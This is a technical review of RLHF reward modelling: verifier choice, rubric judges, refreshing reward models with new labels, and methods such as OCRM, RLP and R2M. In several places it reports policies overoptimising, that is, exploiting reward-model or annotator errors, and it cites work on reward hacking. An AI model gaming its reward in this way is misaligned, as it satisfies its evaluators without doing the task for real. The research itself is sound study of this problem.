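Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers, which compare the policy's answer with a reference. The verifiers were math-verify, a rule-based program; general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task; and GPT-OSS-120B, prompted without further training. The training problems came from two sets, DeepScaleR and the Principia Collection. DeepScaleR has competition problems, mostly with numerical answers. The Principia Collection has graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, which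 can be correct in many different forms. Before this training, the model averaged 13.3 on eight sets of test problems.

| Verifier | Average after DeepScaleR | Average after Principia |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B comes from a different company and model family than the policy, yet using it as the verifier more than doubled the policy's score on both training sets. On DeepScaleR, a simple program did almost as well as the verifier, so most of that gain came from training on problems with checkable answers. On Principia, the policy either improved greatly or got worse, depending on the verifier.

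The decline with general-verifier is surprising because the verifier wasn't especially inaccurate. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the verifiers on 168 answers that math-verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed about. General-verifier agreed with human labels on 83% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the labels on 95%. But about one in six of the answers that general-verifier accepted were wrong. The policy may have learned to produce the kinds of wrong answers that general-verifier accepts, which would be overoptimisation even with a reference answer available.

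This is good evidence that a capable judge with reference answers can train a policy from another family. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't compare it with a matched verifier, so we can't tell whether matching would have helped. But GPT-OSS-120B's 95% agreement on deliberately difficult cases left little room for improvement.

### Judges with rubrics

Rubrics extend the same idea to questions without a single right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge a rubric for each question, asked it whether the response met each criterion, and used the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. They used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, each with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on four sets of medical and scientific questions.

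They also varied what they asked the judge to write. Each row below covers eight comparisons between the two judges, one for each policy on each set of questions. A positive difference means GPT-OSS-20B, the judge from outside the policies' family, produced the better policy.

| What the judge writes | Comparisons won by GPT-OSS-20B | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 7 of 8 | +1.1 |
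| Critique, then a rating from 0 to 10 | 8 of 8 | +1.9 |
| Critique and true or false for all criteria at once | 8 of 8 | +1.9 |
| True or false only | 4 of 8 | +0.1 |
| True or false, then critique | 3 of 8, with one tie | −0.7 |

The outside judge usually did better, but its advantage disappeared when neither judge wrote a critique before its verdict. This small change to the instructions therefore mattered about as much as replacing the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge can reach the wrong verdict by following its own mistaken critique.

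These runs also allow a rough check on whether a judge works better when it comes from the same series as the policy. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shares a series with the Qwen2.5 policy but is from an older generation than the Qwen3 policy. If a shared series helped, GPT-OSS-20B's advantage over it should have been smaller on the Qwen2.5 policy. Averaged over all five rows, that advantage was 1.0 points on the Qwen2.5 policy and 0.7 on the Qwen3 policy, so there is no sign of a benefit. The check is weak because the judges also differ in size and general ability, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

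The results don't show that either judge trained the policies well, because Zhang and colleagues' tables of training results leave out the untrained policies. In their beam search experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answering directly, before training, scored 26.4 on one medical set and 36.5 on one scientific set. After training with GPT-OSS-20B and the standard instructions (the first row above), it scored 28.0 and 33.4. If the two experiments generated and graded responses in the same way, training made the model slightly better on the medical set and worse on the scientific one.

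A more accurate judge didn't always produce a better policy, either. Asking GPT-OSS-20B for ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts made it less accurate for both policies in both subjects, but the policies improved in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only five different rewards, which means many of the eight responses GRPO compares get the same reward. So even with a rubric, an accurate judge suits a policy only if it gives that policy's responses different scores.

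### Outside judges against matched ones

Few experiments compare an outside judge directly with a matched one, but the maths experiment by Whitehouse and colleagues comes close. Using Qwen3-32B without judge training produced a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 8.2 for the judge trained on-policy. However, Qwen3-32B is from the same family as the policy, so the experiment doesn't test a judge from a different family.

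Aggarwal and colleagues, whose paper includes the same project, report that the matched judge also trained the policy better than a prompted GPT-OSS-120B did. This is the most direct evidence against relying on a strong outside judge, at least for maths problems where the judge has no reference answer. They also report that their Qwen judges outperformed Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model from another family, on both maths and open-ended instructions. That comparison is weak evidence about matching, because the Skywork model is also much smaller and gives a score without reasoning first.

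GPT-OSS-120B also labeled the data used to train the matched judge. A team with access to a strong outside model can therefore use it directly as the reward, or have it label the policy's own responses and train a judge on those labels. In this experiment the trained judge produced the better policy, but this required generating and labeling the responses and then training a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs.

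## Does collecting new labels as the policy changes help?

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on the starting policy's responses, then kept it frozen while the policy changed. To keep a reward model matched to the policy, a team can continue collecting labels on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on them. This is the oldest way to refresh a reward model, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) called it "on-policy reward model training". It usually helps, sometimes a great deal, but it made almost no difference on two simple writing tasks. Where it does help, part of the benefit may come from having more labels rather than newer ones.

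### The loop and its choices

Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Get labels for them from people, a stronger model, or a program that checks answers.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, explains that new labels should help because they compare the better responses that the policy writes later. The first reward model learned only from the initial model's responses, which tend to be poor.

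A team first has to decide how often to refresh. If refreshes are rare, the policy has longer to exploit each reward model's errors. If they are frequent, labels have to arrive quickly, and each refresh adds only a few. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a single PPO run and collected more of the labels early on. With $N_0$ labels at the start, $N$ in total and a fraction $f$ of the run complete, their schedule required

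$$l(f) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\big(1 - (1-f)^2\big)$$

labels. Halfway through the run, annotators had to have supplied three quarters of the labels added after the start. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also slowed the labelling rate over time. They wanted a good reward model from the start but needed some labels later to keep up with the policy.

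Developers who collect new labels must also decide whether to keep the old ones. Old labels are already paid for, and they keep examples of bad responses in the training data, but they can outweigh the new ones. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 labels in their Atari experiments. Ziegler and colleagues kept all their labels and retrained the reward model from the original language model at each update.

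After each reward model update, training can either continue from the current policy or restart from the SFT model. Continuing takes less compute but preserves any flaws the policy learned from the previous reward model. Restarting removes those flaws but requires repeating the training. Restarting also makes old labels more useful, because the policy initially produces the kinds of responses those labels cover.

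### Early comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, rather than training language models. They used comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. In one experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. A program that could read the true score labeled the comparisons, so there was no annotator error. The robotics agents had 700 labels with either schedule. The Atari agents had 5,500 when labels were collected throughout training and apparently 5,000 when they were all collected at the beginning, a small difference.

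Collecting all the labels first worked poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The number of labels hardly changed, so the experiment is good evidence that newer labels help. The benefit is probably smaller in RLHF, though, because the early clips came from an untrained agent acting at random, whereas an SFT model can already write reasonable responses.

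Ziegler and colleagues extended the comparison to language models, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters as the policy. In the offline condition, the reward model learned only from the original model's responses. In the online condition, it also learned from the policy's responses as training went on.

In the Reddit summarisation task, which used 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's 71% of the time. The offline summaries were often inaccurate. However, the annotators who judged the summaries came from the same company that had supplied the training labels, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their summarisation policies were exploiting the annotators' rules of thumb. The online policy therefore fitted the annotators' preferences better, which may not be quite the same as writing better summaries.

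The other two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 labels in both conditions, annotators preferred the online policy 50% of the time for tone and 52% for description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. Their other results support this, since quadrupling the offline labels to 20,000 raised the preference rate only to 52% and 53%. The reward model had apparently learned most of what it needed from the first 5,000 labels, so newer or additional labels could add little.

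Larger projects then adopted regular refreshes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, and report that this improved both the data and the models. For Llama 2, Meta also collected preferences in weekly batches, and sampled from its latest chat model before each new round of tuning. These schedules make the dataset larger as well as newer, so an improvement from one version to the next doesn't by itself show that newer responses caused it.

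### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choices one at a time. Their policy was Pythia-410M, fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm. Most of their reward models had 70 million parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they:

1. sampled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy;
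2. labelled the pairs with the gold reward model;
3. trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint;
4. ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

They repeated most versions with eight random seeds.

To compare ways of using old data, they restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round. In the fourth round, they trained the reward model on all 4,000 pairs, on the latest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 from all four rounds. Using all the pairs gave the highest gold reward, especially when the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was 50 to 200 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The sample did slightly better than the latest pairs alone. All three did much better than the first round, where the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats, whereas in the fourth round it stayed positive.

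The version with only the latest pairs gives the cleanest test of newer data, because only the source of the responses changed. It had as many labels as the first round and the same starting reward model and policy, and overoptimisation still fell considerably. This version had four seeds instead of eight because compute was limited.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, these methods did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling all the data.

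Restarting the policy from the SFT model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A compromise, starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights, improved steadily on average but couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly.

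Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al. continued training their policies without a restart and saw no such collapse. Timing probably explains the difference. Both groups refreshed the reward model throughout training, before the policy could move far, whereas Wolf et al. waited for 6,000 PPO steps. A restart may be necessary only when refreshes are that far apart.

For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. One likely reason is that a reward model with 70 million parameters can't fully imitate one with 7 billion, however many labels it gets. The larger reward models did consistently better, which fits this explanation.

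The loop may also never converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem from research on predictions that change what they predict. It guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO can turn a small change in scores into a very different policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The experiment also made overoptimisation unusually easy. The reward models were much smaller than the policy and learned from only 1,000 pairs in the first round. The KL penalty weight was 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. With a stronger penalty, refreshing would probably help less.

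### A program that supplies the labels

When a program can check answers, researchers can update the reward model at every training step. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for maths and coding with a method called PRIME. The program marks a maths answer correct if it matches the reference, and scores code by the share of tests it passes. PRIME uses these results to train a process reward model, which scores each token instead of only the finished response.

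This reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. Its reward for token $y_t$, given the tokens before it, is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model and $\beta$ is 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the SFT model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The rewards for all the tokens add up to a score for the response, and $\sigma$ converts that score into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that these predictions agree with the program's verdicts, so nobody has to label individual steps.

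*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a drawback of this approach. The reward model is trained to fit the total score for a whole response, but the policy learns from scores for parts of it. The total can be right even if the reward model credits the wrong tokens.

In each iteration, PRIME samples four responses to each of 256 problems, checks them, and drops problems that are too easy or too hard. It updates the reward model on the remaining responses, then updates the policy using both the program's verdicts and the token rewards. PRIME uses no KL penalty and never restarts the policy. The policy's average score on seven maths and coding benchmarks rose from 28.8 to 41.0 after 240 steps. With the program's verdicts as the only reward, it reached 36.9.

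Cui and colleagues tested the refresh by comparing three versions of the process reward model. One started as a copy of the SFT model. The other two started from EurusPRM, which the team had trained from the same SFT model on 500,000 responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models.

| Starting point | Updated during training | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Rank of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
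| SFT model | Yes | Rose | 1 |
| EurusPRM | Yes | Rose | 2 |
| EurusPRM | No | Started high, then fell | 3 |

The frozen model's accuracy fell because it lost response match, as Ackermann and colleagues' theory predicts. The policy's mistakes might also have become harder to spot as it improved, but that can't be the main cause, because the updated reward models became more accurate over the same period.

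Cui and colleagues suggest that the SFT model was the best starting point for the reward model because the policy started from it too. But EurusPRM was also built from that model, so all three versions had lineage match. EurusPRM differed in that it had already been trained on other models' responses. That training seems to have done more harm than good, perhaps because the reward model started with strong learned preferences that further training had to undo. A copy of the SFT model starts with none, since $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical and every token gets a reward of zero.

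In an experiment more relevant to lineage, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with process reward models that started from the 3-billion, 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models in the same series. The policies averaged 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 on six maths benchmarks. It therefore made little difference whether the reward model and policy started from exactly the same model, when the reward model came from the same series and kept learning.

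The reward model also did not need to be completely up to date. By default, PRIME scores each batch before updating the reward model on it. Scoring the batch again after the update made the reward model more accurate, but the policy's training rewards were about the same.

### Newer labels or more labels?

Extra labels can reduce overoptimisation even if they aren't collected as the policy changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that larger training sets reduce it. If the policy improves after a team adds a round of labels, the team might have got the same improvement by labelling more of the SFT model's responses at the start, which is simpler.

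This objection applies to the best method in Wolf and colleagues' study. Pooling gave the reward model four times as many pairs in the fourth round as in the first, and Wolf and colleagues attribute much of the method's advantage over the others to this increase. They didn't train a reward model on 4,000 pairs from the SFT model alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required new responses.

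But the number of labels can't explain the whole effect. The latest 1,000 pairs in their study worked much better than the first 1,000, and Christiano and colleagues found a large effect when the numbers of labels were almost equal. In PRIME, the reward model that started from the SFT model learned from at most 1,024 responses per step, or fewer than 250,000 over 240 steps. It still trained a better policy than EurusPRM, which had learned from 500,000 responses before the policy's training began.

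*LIONs* (2024) found a similar advantage for new data in DPO. Training on 10,000 existing pairs and then on 10,000 pairs from the policy's own responses scored about as well on a chat benchmark as training on 100,000 existing pairs. The new pairs did little for benchmarks of knowledge and core abilities. These results show that new pairs help a policy, but only suggest that they would help a reward model as much.

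### When the policy stops varying its responses

New labels can correct an error only if the policy still writes responses that reveal it. Suppose the first reward model wrongly prefers long answers. Training makes the policy's answers longer, and by the next round the policy rarely writes a short one. Annotators then compare mostly long answers, so their labels rarely show that a short answer would have been better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

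Some of the experiments show signs of this. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of their continued policies partly to a loss of variety after prolonged training. When Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a base model without fine-tuning it first, the model's progress levelled off after about 50 steps, and they suspect the same cause.

Even with an error-free checker, a policy that is nearly always right produces few wrong answers for the reward model to learn from. When labels come from people, similar responses are also hard to rank. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation task, annotators chose the best of four summaries, and the researchers agreed with them only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

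Pooling old data and restarting the policy are partial remedies. In the example about length, the first round's pairs probably include some short answers, and a policy restarted from the SFT model would write short answers again. This may partly explain why pooling and restarting worked well for Wolf and colleagues. A team can also add responses from other models, though the training data would then match the policy's responses less closely.

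### Cost and delay

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work. At the US minimum wage, that labor cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. But their annotators needed only three to five seconds per comparison. Comparing two long answers to a technical question takes far longer and may require an expert.

The delay is harder to fix by spending more money. Ziegler and colleagues paused PPO whenever the labels fell behind schedule, and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with annotators to make these pauses less frequent. If labels arrive weekly, many runs will end before the reward model can be updated. Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days each, so labels that arrived a week later could help only a later run. A team that uses human annotators therefore has to slow down training or accept an out-of-date reward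 model for most of it.

A smaller drawback of pooling old data is the extra training. If a team collects 1,000 pairs in each of four rounds and retrains on everything each time, it processes 10,000 pairs in total (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000), compared with 4,000 if it trains on only the latest pairs each round.

PRIME avoids the wait for annotators, and updating its reward model took 151 of the 680 seconds in each training step. But PRIME needs a program that can check the answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to tasks with a simple pass or fail result, although Cui and colleagues also used the share of tests passed as a label for code. No checking program exists for most open-ended writing, so a team has to pay for new judgements or find a way to update the reward model without them.

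## Can a reward model follow the policy without new labels?

Some teams can't afford new labels or can't wait for them. Researchers have proposed several ways to update the reward model using only the old preference pairs, the policy's latest responses and models that are already available. One of these methods has raised gold reward substantially, but most of that gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from a better reward model. No method of this kind can reveal what people think of responses unlike any they have judged.

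### What old labels can't settle

Suppose a policy starts ending its answers with a follow-up question, which no response in the preference data does. Two groups of annotators could agree on every pair in the data even if one group likes follow-up questions and the other finds them annoying. Both groups would then produce the same dataset, and training on it would produce the same policy. A method that uses only the dataset and the policy's responses must produce the same reward model for both groups, and that model will be wrong for at least one of them.

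Refreshing a reward model without new labels can still help in three ways, and the possible improvement depends on which one a method uses. The refresh can move a misspecified reward model's errors away from the responses the policy now writes. It can add an assumption, such as that the policy's most frequent answer is correct, which improves the reward model if the assumption holds. Or it can use another model that has learned something relevant from its own training data.

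### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues designed Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) to correct for the policy's drift from the SFT model. It keeps the old pairs and labels but uses importance weighting to make some pairs count more in the loss.

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ be the SFT model and $\pi_{\mathrm{now}}$ the current policy. The probability of getting a particular labelled pair for a prompt is the probability that the model writes both responses, multiplied by the probability that annotators prefer $y_w$. The weight is this probability under the current policy divided by the same probability under the SFT model:

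$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the SFT model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.4 and 0.2, the current policy would write the pair 2 × 2 = 4 times as often, so the pair gets a weight of 4. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight turns the average over old pairs into the average over pairs from the current policy. With unlimited data, minimising this weighted average gives the best available parameters for the current responses, $\theta_{\mathrm{now}}$.

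The preference probability cancels because annotators judge the text the same way whichever model wrote it. OCRM therefore adds no new judgements and only reweights the existing ones. It also leaves the prompts unchanged, so it does not improve prompt match.

In the earlier example of a straight-line reward model, the SFT model wrote only responses with a level of detail of $x = 0$ or $x = 1$. Reweighting has no effect there, because the only informative comparison is between 0 and 1, and the best slope is 3 whatever weight that comparison gets. If a few of the SFT model's pairs had also compared $x = 3$ with $x = 4$, weighting those pairs heavily would push the slope towards −3, which is right for a policy that now writes such responses. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the formula is always valid in theory, but a real dataset contains only the responses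 that the SFT model happened to write.

A more practical difficulty is that long responses can produce enormous weights. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes multiply. If the policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1.02 times as likely, the ratio for the whole response is $1.02^{1000}$, or about 4 × 10⁸. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, one pair with that weight would outweigh all the others combined by a factor of about 20,000 if their weights were near 1, and the reward model would in effect learn from a single comparison. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a maximum weight ten times as large requires about a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

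A common fix is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, a weight of 4 becomes 2. Flattening makes the estimate steadier but only partly corrects for drift, and at $\eta = 0$ every pair counts equally.

Ackermann and colleagues hardly reweighted the data in their language model experiments. They set $\eta$ to 0.001 and measured each ratio against a mixture of the two policies, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. Together these settings cap every weight at $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. Even if every token in two 106-token responses became 20% less likely, the pair's weight would fall only to about 0.95. Ackermann and colleagues describe the flattening as roughly an average of the per-token ratios, which would be right for 1,000-token responses, but theirs were about a tenth as long.

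### Where OCRM's gains come from

OCRM would ideally retrain the reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much computing. The practical version works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on pairs from the SFT model.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Recalculate the weights with the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same pairs.
4. Continue PPO from the current policy, but measure the KL penalty from that policy instead of from the SFT model. Reset the value network and the optimiser.

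Further rounds repeat steps 3 and 4. The gold reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, labelled the 278,496 training pairs and judged the final policies against the reference responses in each dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent. "Two rounds" means one round with the original reward model and one with a corrected version.

| Task and policy | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
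|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO) | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three rounds of OCRM beat ordinary training by 9 to 28 points on summarisation and by about 3 on the chatbot task. The 28-point gain is probably inflated, since PPO did worse with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia than with the 1-billion-parameter one, and only the first row averages several random seeds. Even so, gold reward did improve. In a further test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds of OCRM. Those three rounds took only 653 minutes, compared with 549 for the same amount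 of ordinary PPO.

It is much less clear that the improvement came from correcting the reward model. Moving the KL reference alone, as described earlier, raised the win rate in one run from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement therefore required no change to the reward model, and a team could get it by only resetting the reference, as a method called ProRL does.

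The remaining 1 to 4 points might come from the weights, or from retraining itself, which may give the reward model different errors and stop the policy from exploiting the old ones. Separating the two would require retraining with equal weights ($\eta = 0$), which Ackermann and colleagues don't report. They did try four values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.03, without the mixture. The win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no visible trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

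Retraining the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining it every 100,000. This doesn't support the drift explanation either, since more frequent retraining should help if the main benefit were keeping the reward model current. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value network, which starts afresh at each retraining and stays inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples.

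Importance weighting did work as intended in their toy problem, where the policy picks a point in a square and the full weights were used without flattening. Retraining restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. Nobody has yet shown the same effect cleanly with language models, whose responses are far longer than a pair of coordinates.

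OCRM also needs the probability that the original model gave to each response. A team can calculate this easily if it sampled the pairs from its own SFT model, but usually can't if it used a public dataset, because those responses come from many models, some available only through an API.

### Making labels from the policy's responses

Unlike OCRM, an earlier method called Reward Learning on Policy (RLP) trains the reward model on the policy's new text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first ran ordinary RLHF with LLaMA-7B, then sampled ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy. They retrained the reward model on the old preference pairs and these samples, then trained a new policy from the SFT model. They tested two ways of using the samples.

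RLP-UML (UML stands for unsupervised multi-view learning) adapts the reward model's internal representation. It treats two of the policy's responses to the same prompt as two views of the same content. An extra loss term trains the reward model to represent what the two responses share and ignore what differs, on the assumption that the differences are superficial. This is an odd goal for a reward model, which is meant to score two responses to the same prompt differently. The Bradley-Terry loss on the old pairs presumably stops the reward model from discarding the differences that matter to people.

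RLP-SPG, short for synthetic preference generation, turns the samples into preference pairs:

1. A separate language model groups the ten responses by meaning, putting two responses together if each implies the other.
2. If the largest group has fewer than half the responses, the method skips the prompt.
3. Otherwise, the response in that group with the highest reward becomes the preferred one, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one.

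For example, if seven responses give Canberra as the capital of Australia and three give Sydney, the reward model learns to prefer Canberra. The new signal comes from agreement among the policy's own responses. It helps when the policy's most common answer is right, but if seven responses had said Sydney, the reward model would have learned to prefer Sydney.

Agreement is even less useful on open-ended prompts. When Lang and colleagues asked for a five-word sentence describing the user's day, the largest group contained only four of the ten responses, so the method skipped the prompt. They found that subjective and creative prompts, where a team most needs to know what people like, tend to fail the test.

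The resulting labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators (language models prompted to imitate people) only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the two responses with the old reward model gave 56% agreement, and having the policy choose gave 52%. The preferred responses were also longer, averaging 510 characters compared with 449 for the others, so the reward model may partly have learned from these pairs to favour length.

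Unlike most work on this question, the experiment included human judges. They compared each policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model:

| Method | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| PPO | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| RLP-UML | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| RLP-SPG | 57.4 | 50.2 |

RLP-SPG gains 2.3 points with human judges. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the gap. Lang and colleagues also took the PPO figures from the original AlpacaFarm paper instead of running PPO again, so a difference between the two groups of annotators could matter as much as the method. When they used the old reward model's rankings as labels, without grouping the responses by meaning, the simulated win rate was 48.9, which is most of the way from PPO's to RLP-SPG's.

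Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented RLP-SPG and got worse results. On summarisation, it scored 57.1 with Pythia 1B and 72.8 with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, below PPO's 62.9 and 80.5. On the chatbot task, it scored higher than PPO with Pythia (23.6 against 21.3) but lower with Qwen (60.8 against 66.1). They gave RLP-SPG fewer training samples than PPO on summarisation, and their version may differ from the original, but the method clearly isn't a dependable improvement over PPO.

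### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Other methods update the reward model at every step of the policy's training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, R2M, which also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states for each response, along with the response's text. Hidden states are the internal vectors a language model uses to represent each token. They change whenever the policy's weights change, so they give the reward model some information about the policy's current state.

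Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the system saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. A small attention module extracts a summary of the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. Early in training, the reward model's own representation gets nearly all the weight. The share from the hidden states grows as training goes on.
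3. The reward model scores the responses, and RLOO or GRPO updates the policy.
4. In each group, the response with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. The attention module and the scoring layer train on these pairs, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

The labels in the last step are the reward model's own rankings. If it overrates long answers, the longest answer in a group may become the preferred one, and training strengthens the bias. Any new information has to come from the hidden states. Huang and colleagues found that, in the policy's deeper layers, two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels. Hidden states could therefore help a reward model separate good responses from bad ones. But they reflect what the policy has learned, which doesn't include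 what people think of responses that nobody has judged.

An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.3, is meant to counteract the flat signal when a group's scores are nearly equal. It pushes the scores of a few responses away from the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that this can't create differences where none exist, because the gradient is zero when all the scores are equal. However, the term first divides by the spread of the scores, so it treats scores of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.03 exactly like scores of 0, 1 and 3, and any tiny difference activates it, whether or not the difference reflects quality.

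The paper's theorem doesn't show that R2M tracks the policy either. It bounds the reward model's error by the sum of two terms, one for its general inaccuracy and one that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Informative hidden states shrink the first term, but R2M doesn't change the second.

The experiments are more encouraging. The chat experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The table gives results with RLOO. The chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge and adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column shows the win rate on Reddit summarisation.

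| Reward model | Chat, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Frozen | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further on existing labelled pairs | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating the scoring layer without hidden states helped slightly on chat but lowered the summarisation win rate by more than 8 points, so training a reward model on its own rankings can evidently do serious harm. R2M, which uses the hidden states, did better on all three tasks, so they seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama policy scored 25.4, lower than with the frozen reward model.

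R2M's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose, from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. This increase is surprisingly large without new labels, and it suggests that the policy's hidden states contain information the reward model lacked. But other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so the test measures general accuracy rather than on-policy accuracy. R2M may work mainly by combining information from two models, much as an ensemble does.

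### Improving the reward model on its own scores

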